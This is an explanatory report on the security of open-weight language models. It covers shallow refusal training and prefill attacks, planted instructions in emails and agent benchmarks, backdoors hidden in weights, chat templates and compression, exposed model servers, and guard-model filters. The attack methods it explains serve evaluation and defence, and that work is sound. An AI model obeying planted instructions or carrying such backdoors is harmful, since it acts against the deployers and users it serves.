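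As an invented example, suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the tuned model gives the refusal a probability of 98% and the untuned model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.8, using natural logarithms. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the tuned model might give one continuation 60% and the untuned model 58%. The divergence is then less than 0.001, so refusal training has almost no influence at that point.

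Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters, where the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They also made the untuned models begin their replies with a short refusal. With the most effective opening for each model, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The untuned models could already continue a refusal, so refusal training needed to do little more than teach them to start one.

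Such shallow training can appear to work because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes the first token of a harmful reply very unlikely, the whole reply becomes very unlikely, even if the probability of every later token stays close to one. A test that lets the model begin its own replies would therefore find almost nothing wrong.

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies rarely begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead reward or penalise replies that the model generates, a model that has learned to start with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to recover from.

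Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. Once a reply has started in one direction, a language model tends to continue it. If the untuned model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, then small changes to the weights can alter the probabilities at that position only at a rate below

C × √(2ε)

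where C is a constant. Training therefore has little effect on tokens that the model could already predict. When ε is 0.001, the limit is about 0.045C. But in their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the limit is simply C, which rules out very little. The measurements support the general explanation, since later tokens were much easier to predict than the first ones, but they do not satisfy the theorem's strict assumption.

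Newer models have the same weakness. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports refusals concentrated at the start of replies in a Llama 3 model, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as normal for current models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs largely settled whether to refuse in the first sentence of their reasoning, before the reply begins, and that even similar opening sentences could lead to different outcomes.

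### Control over how a reply begins

In an ordinary chat service, the user writes a message and the provider's software has the model begin the reply. Someone who runs the model controls that software, so they can write the beginning of the reply themselves, and the model will continue as if it had written those words. They also control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, so they can make it choose a likely refusal less often.

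Input and output controls both matter when refusal training depends on the first few tokens of a reply. When Qi and colleagues started the tuned models' replies with the opening of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. In a separate test on the tuned Llama 2 model, changing how the software sampled tokens led to a success rate of about 55% on the same 330 requests.

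A hosted service can also let customers write the start of the model's reply, as Anthropic did for Claude in 2024, but the provider can withdraw the feature.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) conclude in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that attacks that control the start of a reply work consistently against all major current open-weight models, although some large reasoning models resist generic ones.

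### Training refusals to reach deeper

Qi and colleagues proposed teaching a model to recover after a bad start. They made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, part of a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model had to produce the refusal even though the harmful answer had already begun. They mixed these with ordinary requests x′ and the model's original answers y′ to keep it useful. Training minimised the average of

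α × [−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) × [−log p(y′ | x′)]

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely after k harmful tokens, and the second falls as the model keeps its normal answers. The number α, set to 0.2 here, balances the two terms. In half of the refusal examples k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the other half it ranged from 1 to 100.

The researchers applied this to a Llama 2 chat model that already had refusal training:

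| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised prompt text, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-optimised prompt text, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed token sampling, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed token sampling, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

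The model lost little of its usefulness. Its answers to ordinary requests beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) later retested the method on the same Llama 2 model and also found it effective. The success rate of attacks on the start of the reply fell from 23.0% to 0.8%, and that of attacks using optimised prompts fell from 51.0% to 1.6%.

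The method worked less well much further into a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful answers already hundreds or thousands of tokens long and checked whether the next 50 tokens contained a refusal. At a depth of 500 tokens, models with the deeper training refused about 40% of the time on average. A Gemma 2 model refused between 47% and 61% of the time with this training, depending on the set of requests, and almost never without it. Qi and colleagues' examples had gone no deeper than 100 tokens, so the training had an effect beyond the positions it covered, but the effect weakened with distance.

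Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training mostly moves the failure to a later point. In their tests, ordinary models including gpt-oss normally refused almost every harmful request, but refused less than 10% when the reply began with 25 harmful tokens. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which they consider deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 such tokens. They detected refusals by looking for standard phrases, so some replies not counted as refusals may have been useless or evasive, but the decline is too steep for that to be the likely explanation.

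Depth may also be the wrong goal. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could turn a reply harmful even after the model had written a long, correct refusal. They argue that a model should learn to recover wherever harmful text appears. Their first attempt at such training improved resistance to this attack and was competitive against several others.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations could be used to detect a harmful reply even while the model kept writing it. Their solution is a small classifier that reads the activations at intervals, and it stopped nearly all the harmful replies in their tests. But the classifier has to run beside the model, so someone who runs a private copy can leave it out.

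Other researchers have tried to put the safety decision into the model's reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a method that keeps the KL divergence high throughout the reasoning and answer on safety prompts, but low on general ones. This shows that training can affect later tokens, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is hard to attack, because the divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not whether they improved. *ShallowDefend* instead trains the model to write a short assessment of the request before deciding how to answer. The effect of training spreads across that assessment and fades after the decision. Someone running the model on a private computer can also edit the assessment.

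### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Government tests of a newer model found stronger refusals in some areas and none in others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026 and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters.

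The clearest contrast was in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its replies less detailed. But the model never refused during ten tasks to build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, though each task could run to 300 messages.

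CAISI explains that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when a request lacks openly malicious framing. A learned tendency to refuse would produce this result, because a request with a stated criminal purpose resembles the examples in refusal training, while a technical task resembles ordinary programming. Security researchers also build test attacks to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that always refused such tasks would be less useful to them.

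The nonprofit SaferAI got less favourable results. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The hacking results are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks also lacked an openly malicious purpose.

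CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. The American models ran with their providers' filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any. The comparison realistically reflects what users can get from each model, but it cannot show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from refusal training.

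CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts, while someone with the weights can also remove the refusals. Its jailbreak tests also used only single requests with existing jailbreaks, so they are closer to Cisco's single-prompt test than to its conversations. In Cisco's study, the older GLM-4.5-Air went from 7% on single prompts to 48% in conversations.

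GLM-5.2 compared most favorably with earlier Chinese open-weight models in resisting agent hijacking. CAISI placed it in a simulated office with email, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions. For each situation, the testers chose the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The automated test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions, so the ranking could change in other settings.

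## How outsiders manipulate a system built on an open model

Outsiders can turn an assistant built on an open-weight model against the company that runs it. They can hide instructions in text the assistant reads, publish an altered copy of a model and wait for someone to download it, or connect to a server its owner has left open to the internet.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

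Secure software keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes, but language models have no strict separation of this kind. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with the other material for a task in a single input. Suppose s is the system prompt, u is the user's request and d is a set of emails that the assistant has fetched. The chat template T joins them into one text,

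x = T(s, u, d)

and the model calculates each next token from all of x. Every word in the emails can affect the reply. The assistant couldn't summarise the emails otherwise, but it also means that a sentence in an email can work as an instruction.

The markers in the chat template reduce the confusion. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses a template with a separate role for untrusted data, alongside the usual system and user roles. Well-written software prevents text in an email from producing the real markers, so the sender cannot end the data section and start a new user message. The sender can still write text that looks like a marker or an earlier part of the conversation, and this may fool the model.

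Developers also train models to give the system prompt and the user priority over any instructions in fetched text. Like refusal training, this makes the unwanted behavior less likely but does not rule it out. It also depends on the deployer's software putting each piece of text in the right part of the prompt. If the software inserts emails into the user's message, the model has no reliable way to tell that the user did not write them.

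### A planted instruction in an email

A small firm might run an email assistant on a downloaded model. When the manager asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model calls a tool, a program it can use to fetch information or take an action, and the firm's software adds the text of the messages to the conversation. One message is a garden centre's newsletter containing a request that any AI assistant reading it finish with a tip about watering tomatoes.

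A model that treats the newsletter as data will summarise it and perhaps mention the strange sentence. If the model adds the tip, the garden centre has hijacked the model, because the manager never asked for gardening advice.

The tip is harmless, but the same mistake is serious when the assistant can send messages or delete files. Anyone who knows the firm's email address could then try to control the assistant without a password or access to the firm's computers.

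The missing check is an input filter, such as a guard model, that covers fetched text as well as the user's messages. Even if the planted sentence goes undetected, the firm can limit the damage by having the software require the manager's approval before the assistant sends or deletes anything.

### How AgentDojo tests for hijacking

*AgentDojo* (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, introduced a leading benchmark for this weakness. The benchmark simulates a bank account, a travel booking service, a workplace chat, and an office with email and a calendar. Each security test gives the agent a legitimate task and plants a malicious one in material the agent will read while doing it. The original version had 97 legitimate tasks and 629 security tests.

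According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the planted text appears where untrusted material would naturally be, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated environment for changes, such as whether money has moved. Because no person or language model has to interpret the agent's reply, this method avoids many of the grading errors that affect jailbreak tests.

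Researchers using AgentDojo usually report the attack success rate and the agent's utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks it completes. Both matter because an agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked but also completes no legitimate tasks.

The main weakness of AgentDojo's standard attacks is that they are fixed, while real attackers can adapt. In January 2025, CAISI reported tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model that had resisted these attacks better than most. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed attacks for that model and tested them on tasks they hadn't used during development. The best one succeeded 81% of the time.

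Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The increase was limited because some attacks were very unlikely to succeed however often CAISI repeated them.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A company that hosts one of these models itself would also start from the downloaded weights.

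Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

R1-0528 also responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A deployer would face this problem if a hostile customer typed such a jailbreak into its chatbot. Filters on requests and replies might have stopped these exchanges.

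The size of the gap is hard to interpret on its own, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a deployer. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are hosted models, so their providers' filters may have contributed to their results. The evaluation also had a political purpose. CAISI's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, who calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

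One of the American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, is open-weight, and later tests produced a very different ranking. The evaluation therefore does not show that open models, or Chinese ones, are weak in general.

### Newer open models

GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried in 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 newer open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. Reflection adapted AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, to run in its own agent software. In each test, an attacker's message posed as the user and asked the agent to complete a malicious task first. Reflection then repeated the tests after adding a short policy to the agent's instructions, which stated that fetched text is data and that only the user can tell the agent what to do.

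| Model | AgentDojo version, no policy | AgentDojo version, with policy | AgentDyn version, no policy | AgentDyn version, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
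| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The five models with the lowest attack success rates on the AgentDojo version are all Chinese, and gpt-oss-120b did far worse than any of them. Reflection's own model came eighth on that version, so the company does not seem to have chosen a test that flattered it. Nemotron's low rates are weaker evidence of resistance to attack, because it may have ignored many planted instructions simply by doing little. Without any attack, it completed only 61% of the legitimate tasks in one benchmark and 22% in the other.

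Hijacking may still be possible when the measured rate is 0.0%. Reflection ran 949 attacks on each model in the AgentDojo version. If the attacks were independent, a true success rate of p would produce no successes with probability (1 − p)⁹⁴⁹, which is above 5% when p is below about 0.3%. That limit applies only to the attack Reflection used, and the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much the success rate can change when someone designs an attack for a particular model.

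The policy is still worth having. It takes a few lines of text, and it cut Inkling's rate from 43.4% to 1.1% without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. A deployer who downloads only the weights would not get the policy, because it is part of Reflection's agent software.

Small, older models are probably much easier to manipulate. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in documents and found average success rates of 84% to 90% against three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rate was 56% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models were also the smallest in the comparison, so the gap may have little to do with their public weights. The gap still matters to a firm that picks a small model because it fits on a cheap computer.

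### Attackers who adapt

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people could see the results of their attacks and try again. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. In one, an assistant marked an email about an important deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

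Participants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both hosted models. The open-weight models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families, and attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time.

If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 14 attempts at Kimi K2's rate and 138 at Opus 4.5's. These figures are only a guide, because participants varied in skill and learned as they went. Participants also knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to make it take.

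Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. Practising on a weak open model therefore gains an attacker little against the strongest hosted models.

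An attacker who learns which open-weight model a company runs can download the same model and practise in private, so the company sees nothing until the final attempt. A hosted provider has a chance to notice someone testing thousands of variations of an attack on its service.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can build some resistance to this manipulation into the weights. Deployers have no reason to remove this defence because it protects them, whereas refusal training is fragile in a downloaded model partly because the model's holder may want to remove it.

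Chen and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, made their training examples from ordinary requests. In one, the user wants a recipe for a dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good reply g is the recipe and the bad reply b is an answer about yoga. For the full input x, training minimises

−log σ(β × log [π(g | x) ÷ π₀(g | x)] − β × log [π(b | x) ÷ π₀(b | x)])

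where π gives the probabilities of the model in training, π₀ gives those of the original model, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ turns any number into one between zero and one. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the recipe while halving that of the yoga answer, the loss falls to 0.22.

SecAlign, an earlier version of the method, always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's real request, so the model sometimes returned nothing. When the researchers put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead, a Llama model's utility on AgentDojo rose from 15.5% to 84.5%.

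| Model | Attack success rate, before and after training | Utility without attacks, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% → 1.9% | 59.8% → 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.9% → 1.2% | 56.7% → 54.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% → 0.7% | 43.3% → 42.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 26.7% → 2.2% | 89.7% → 87.6% |

All four models became harder to hijack with these fixed attacks, and three lost only one or two percentage points of utility. The large gain for Llama 3.3 is unusual. The training seems to have fixed faults in how that model called its tools, but Chen and colleagues could not establish why.

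Tailored attacks remained much more effective. On a separate set of requests, the researchers used the model's weights to calculate text meant to make it follow a planted instruction. This worked 98.1% of the time on the original Llama 3.3 and 47.1% of the time after training. Anyone can make such calculations on an open-weight model, so attackers can also optimise against a published defence. In the competition, Meta's SecAlign-70B was among the open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust.

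### Backdoors in model files

An outsider can also manipulate a deployer's system through the model file. People often download a copy that someone other than the developer has fine-tuned or compressed. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people handle a model, one of them is more likely to add harmful behaviour. That behaviour may be a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase.

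A model's weights can contain a backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) studied small, targeted changes to 18 finished models from 14 families. A changed model can behave normally except when the trigger appears. In separate experiments, changed models produced text in the format of a tool call, though Tanveer did not establish that a real system would have acted on it.

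An outsider could also tamper with the chat template. In GGUF, a common format for downloaded models, a single file holds the weights and the template, and the software that runs the model loads both automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that changing the template requires no training. An altered template could add a hidden instruction to a conversation under certain conditions without changing the weights, so a deployer who compared only the weights with the developer's published version would find nothing wrong.

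Compression can be the trigger as well. To save memory, software rounds each weight w to a multiple of some step Δ:

q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ)

If the rounding step Δ is 0.1, a weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 becomes 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1. Rounding errors are usually roughly random and do little damage. But someone who controls the original weights can set those weights so that the errors together produce a chosen behaviour that appears only in the compressed model.

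*Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack on GGUF compression. In *AGENTQ* (2026), a model at full precision answered an ordinary question about an investment with the correct tool call in all ten runs. After compression to four bits per weight, it made the same call in all ten runs, then made others that nobody had requested. The file on disk was the same both times because the software compressed the weights as it loaded them.

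Many small deployers use compressed models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* surveyed model servers that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 72% of the compression formats in use were four-bit.

An adapter can also carry a backdoor. Many people customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only an adapter, without changing the trusted model or knowing how the victim will compress it.

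### Why tests can miss a backdoor

A deployer who tests a model on ordinary prompts is unlikely to come across a trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, a million test prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The attacker knows the trigger and can use it on the first try.

A deployer needs to test the exact system it will run, including the template, any adapter and the compression. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports translation models that never confused friend and foe in tests at full precision but swapped the two in up to 85% of cases after compression. The effect varied with the compression method, so a clean result for one method did not guarantee the same for another.

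### What provenance checks can establish

Provenance means where a file came from and who has changed it. The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one character of the template changes the hash, so if a download's hash matches the one on the developer's site, the download is almost certainly identical to the developer's file. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file.

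Neither check shows that the file is harmless. A developer can sign a model without knowing that it has a backdoor, and the compressed model in *AGENTQ* came from a file whose hash would still have matched. The checks also cannot link a stranger's compressed copy to the original, because compression changes the file and therefore its hash. A deployer can avoid that problem by downloading the developer's original, verifying it and compressing it in-house, but would still have to test the compressed model.

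For a deeper examination, Tanveer compares the suspect weights with a trusted original, searches for possible triggers, and analyzes the model's activations and outputs. Small companies rarely have the staff for this, and Tanveer notes that a model may go into use without anyone screening its weights.

A hosted provider controls the path from training to the running model, so its customers don't have to choose a file, but they can't inspect the weights and have to trust the provider. A deployer with its own copy can inspect everything but has to arrange the inspection. An output filter or a log of tool calls would also help against some backdoors. The extra calls in *AGENTQ* would have been easy to see in a log, even for someone who didn't know the cause.

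### Servers without a login

The third route is to send requests directly to a model exposed to the internet, which requires no hidden text or altered file. Ollama, a popular free program for running language models, has no login by default. That is reasonable for one person using a model on one computer, because Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. SentinelLABS explains that changing one setting makes it reachable from the internet. Someone might do this to use a model from another office, but the program will then accept requests from anyone who finds it. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), the maintainers have made clear that they do not plan to add a login.

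Estimates of how many servers are exposed differ widely. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives two, and ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) gives the highest.

| Reported by | Exposed Ollama servers | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers without a login in LeakIX's scans, February 2026 |
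| Elzer and colleagues | Nearly 20,000 | Listings on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices |
| Elzer and colleagues | 152,137 | All those seen by another research team over 362 days |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | All those seen over 293 days |
| ThaiCERT | More than 300,000 | Servers that a newly found flaw might affect, May 2026 |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from how long each search lasted. In the SentinelLABS study, done with the internet-scanning company Censys, 36% of the servers appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how many servers are open on a given day, and the higher ones to how many people have left a server open at some point.

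An outsider who finds such a server can use the model while the owner pays for the electricity. LeakIX says that outsiders can sometimes also copy a company's own fine-tuned weights. The risk is greater when the model can use tools to act, and 48% of the servers in SentinelLABS's survey advertised tool support.

The missing control is an account check, which a hosted service makes before it accepts any request. Content filters are a poor substitute. If a company puts its filter in its website but leaves the model server open, outsiders can bypass the filter by sending requests directly to the server.

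### What four decoy servers recorded

Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark built imitation Ollama servers to find out who would contact them. These decoys, called honeypots, have no real users, so every visitor is at least slightly suspicious. The researchers put two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other remembered earlier requests and could answer simple prompts such as sums.

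The decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. The average of about 870 a day per decoy is misleading because a few addresses were extremely active. One sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all interactions recorded.

Most of the traffic looked like automated discovery. About 79% of the interactions were requests for the server's list of models or its Ollama version. Another 19% were prompts to the supposed model, and more than half of those were arithmetic problems, such as multiplying two small numbers. The visitors who sent these were probably checking whether a working model was there.

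The researchers recorded 3,983 attempts by visitors to add, change, delete or copy out models. Nearly all of these were requests to download a model onto the server, and 501 of them were for models modified to remove their refusals. Other visitors tried to read private files and passwords, or to install software that would use the server to mine cryptocurrency. A few tried to create altered models under the names of well-known ones. Some of these altered models had instructions to ask for a payment in Bitcoin, so the server owner's users would have received the demand.

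A login would have blocked all of these requests unless the visitor had stolen a password or found a flaw in the login. Most of the requests were commands to the server and never reached a model, so an input filter would have missed them.

The study cannot show what the visitors would have done with a working model. The decoys had no language model behind them, so someone who asked a moderately difficult question would have received a poor answer and might have left. Visitors asked for plainly harmful material in only 19 prompts. Perhaps few wanted any, or perhaps those who did had already recognised the decoy.

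The decoys also could not show how often the attacks would have worked on a real server. Elzer and colleagues saw no planted instructions in documents and no use of the servers to attack other people, but the decoys had no agent to read a document and no model to help with an attack. Each address cannot be counted as a separate attacker, because one person can use many addresses and some visitors were legitimate services that scan the whole internet for research.

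## Filters that a deployer can add, and what they catch

A login keeps strangers from using a deployer's model, but it doesn't stop customers from asking for something harmful. The deployer can add input and output filters to address this, and several good ones are free to download. In tests, the best catch more than nine in ten plainly harmful requests. They do much worse on long texts and unfamiliar attacks, and where harmful requests are rare, most of what they flag is likely to be harmless.

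### Four kinds of filter

Pattern rules look for text with a particular form. A rule for payment cards might search for 16 digits and then check whether the last one fits a formula based on the others. François and colleagues list several open tools, including Presidio, which finds and hides personal details such as names and card numbers, and Gitleaks, which looks for passwords left in program code. Pattern rules are fast and predictable, but they can't detect a request for help with card fraud if it contains no card number.

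A small classifier is a model trained to score text for one or a few properties, such as insults or signs of a jailbreak. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and the larger one takes about 0.03 seconds to check a text. Some classifiers miss harmful requests in technical language. *ExpGuard* (2026), whose researchers built a competing filter, reports that Detoxify, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service all scored below 1% on harmful material from professional fields. OpenAI's service does far better on ordinary harmful requests.

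Guard models are larger and can use more of the context. A programmable rule system, such as NeMo Guardrails, connects the other kinds of filter and controls what happens after each result. A bank could use one to remove card numbers, send the remaining text to a guard model, and give a fixed reply to questions unrelated to banking.

### How a guard model reaches a decision

Suppose a deployer does not want its assistant to explain how to make weapons. The deployer's software puts that rule and the conversation into the guard model's chat template, followed by a question about whether the conversation breaks the rule. The guard model then calculates probabilities for its next token, as a chat model does.

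Google's ShieldGemma answers with "Yes" or "No". According to *DARWIN* (2026), software can get a decision by comparing the probabilities of the two words. They also give a score:

s = p(Yes) ÷ [p(Yes) + p(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.24 and "No" has 0.56, the score is 0.3. The deployer chooses a threshold, and the software flags text whose score reaches it. It would flag this text at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5.

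Llama Guard outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which gives the deployer coarse control over how strict the filter is. In strict mode the deployer treats controversial text as harmful, and in loose mode it lets that text through.

The deployer also has to decide whether the software blocks flagged text, sends it to a second check, passes it to a human reviewer or just records it. The software also needs a rule for cases where the guard model returns no usable label. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that NVIDIA's Nemotron guard answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and an older version of IBM's Granite Guardian did so in 11.1%. If the software treats a missing label as permission, the request reaches the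 main model.

### Current open guard models compared

Most published scores come from companies that make filters. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who have no filter of their own, compared 33 filters from 17 developers in *BELLS-O* (2026). Their request test used 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. A separate test covered replies. In the table, detection is the share of harmful texts that a filter flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flagged.

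| Guard model | Parameters | Where its rules come from | Detection, requests | Detection, replies | False-alarm rate, requests | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 8 billion | Fixed categories | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | Built-in criteria, or the deployer's own | 93.1% | 91.3% | 0.3% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | A policy the deployer writes | 89.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 s |
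| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Fixed categories | 70.4% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | Fixed categories | 18.3% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

All five models can check both requests and replies. Llama Guard 4 also accepts images, so a text-only test doesn't cover everything it can check. The times are only roughly comparable because Waibl and colleagues ran three of the models on their own hardware and accessed gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 over the internet.

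Among these filters, size doesn't predict accuracy well. A Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters detected 92.7% of the harmful requests, far more than Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion. A deployer short of memory could therefore start with the small Qwen3Guard model.

A deployer can also ask an ordinary chat model whether a request is harmful. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% of harmful requests this way. Its difference from Qwen3Guard was small enough to be due to chance, but it took almost four times as long as Qwen3Guard.

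The test was fairly easy, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests. *Exstill* (2026) reports more false alarms, with gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagging between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items drawn from public benchmarks. Those benchmarks probably contain more harmless text that sounds dangerous. The hospital administrator's question about attack code is closer to that kind of text.

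### Following a deployer's own policy

*TRACE* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma as not supporting user-defined categories. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies a written policy with each text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI released versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It later published ready-made policies, which deployers can edit, for products used by teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

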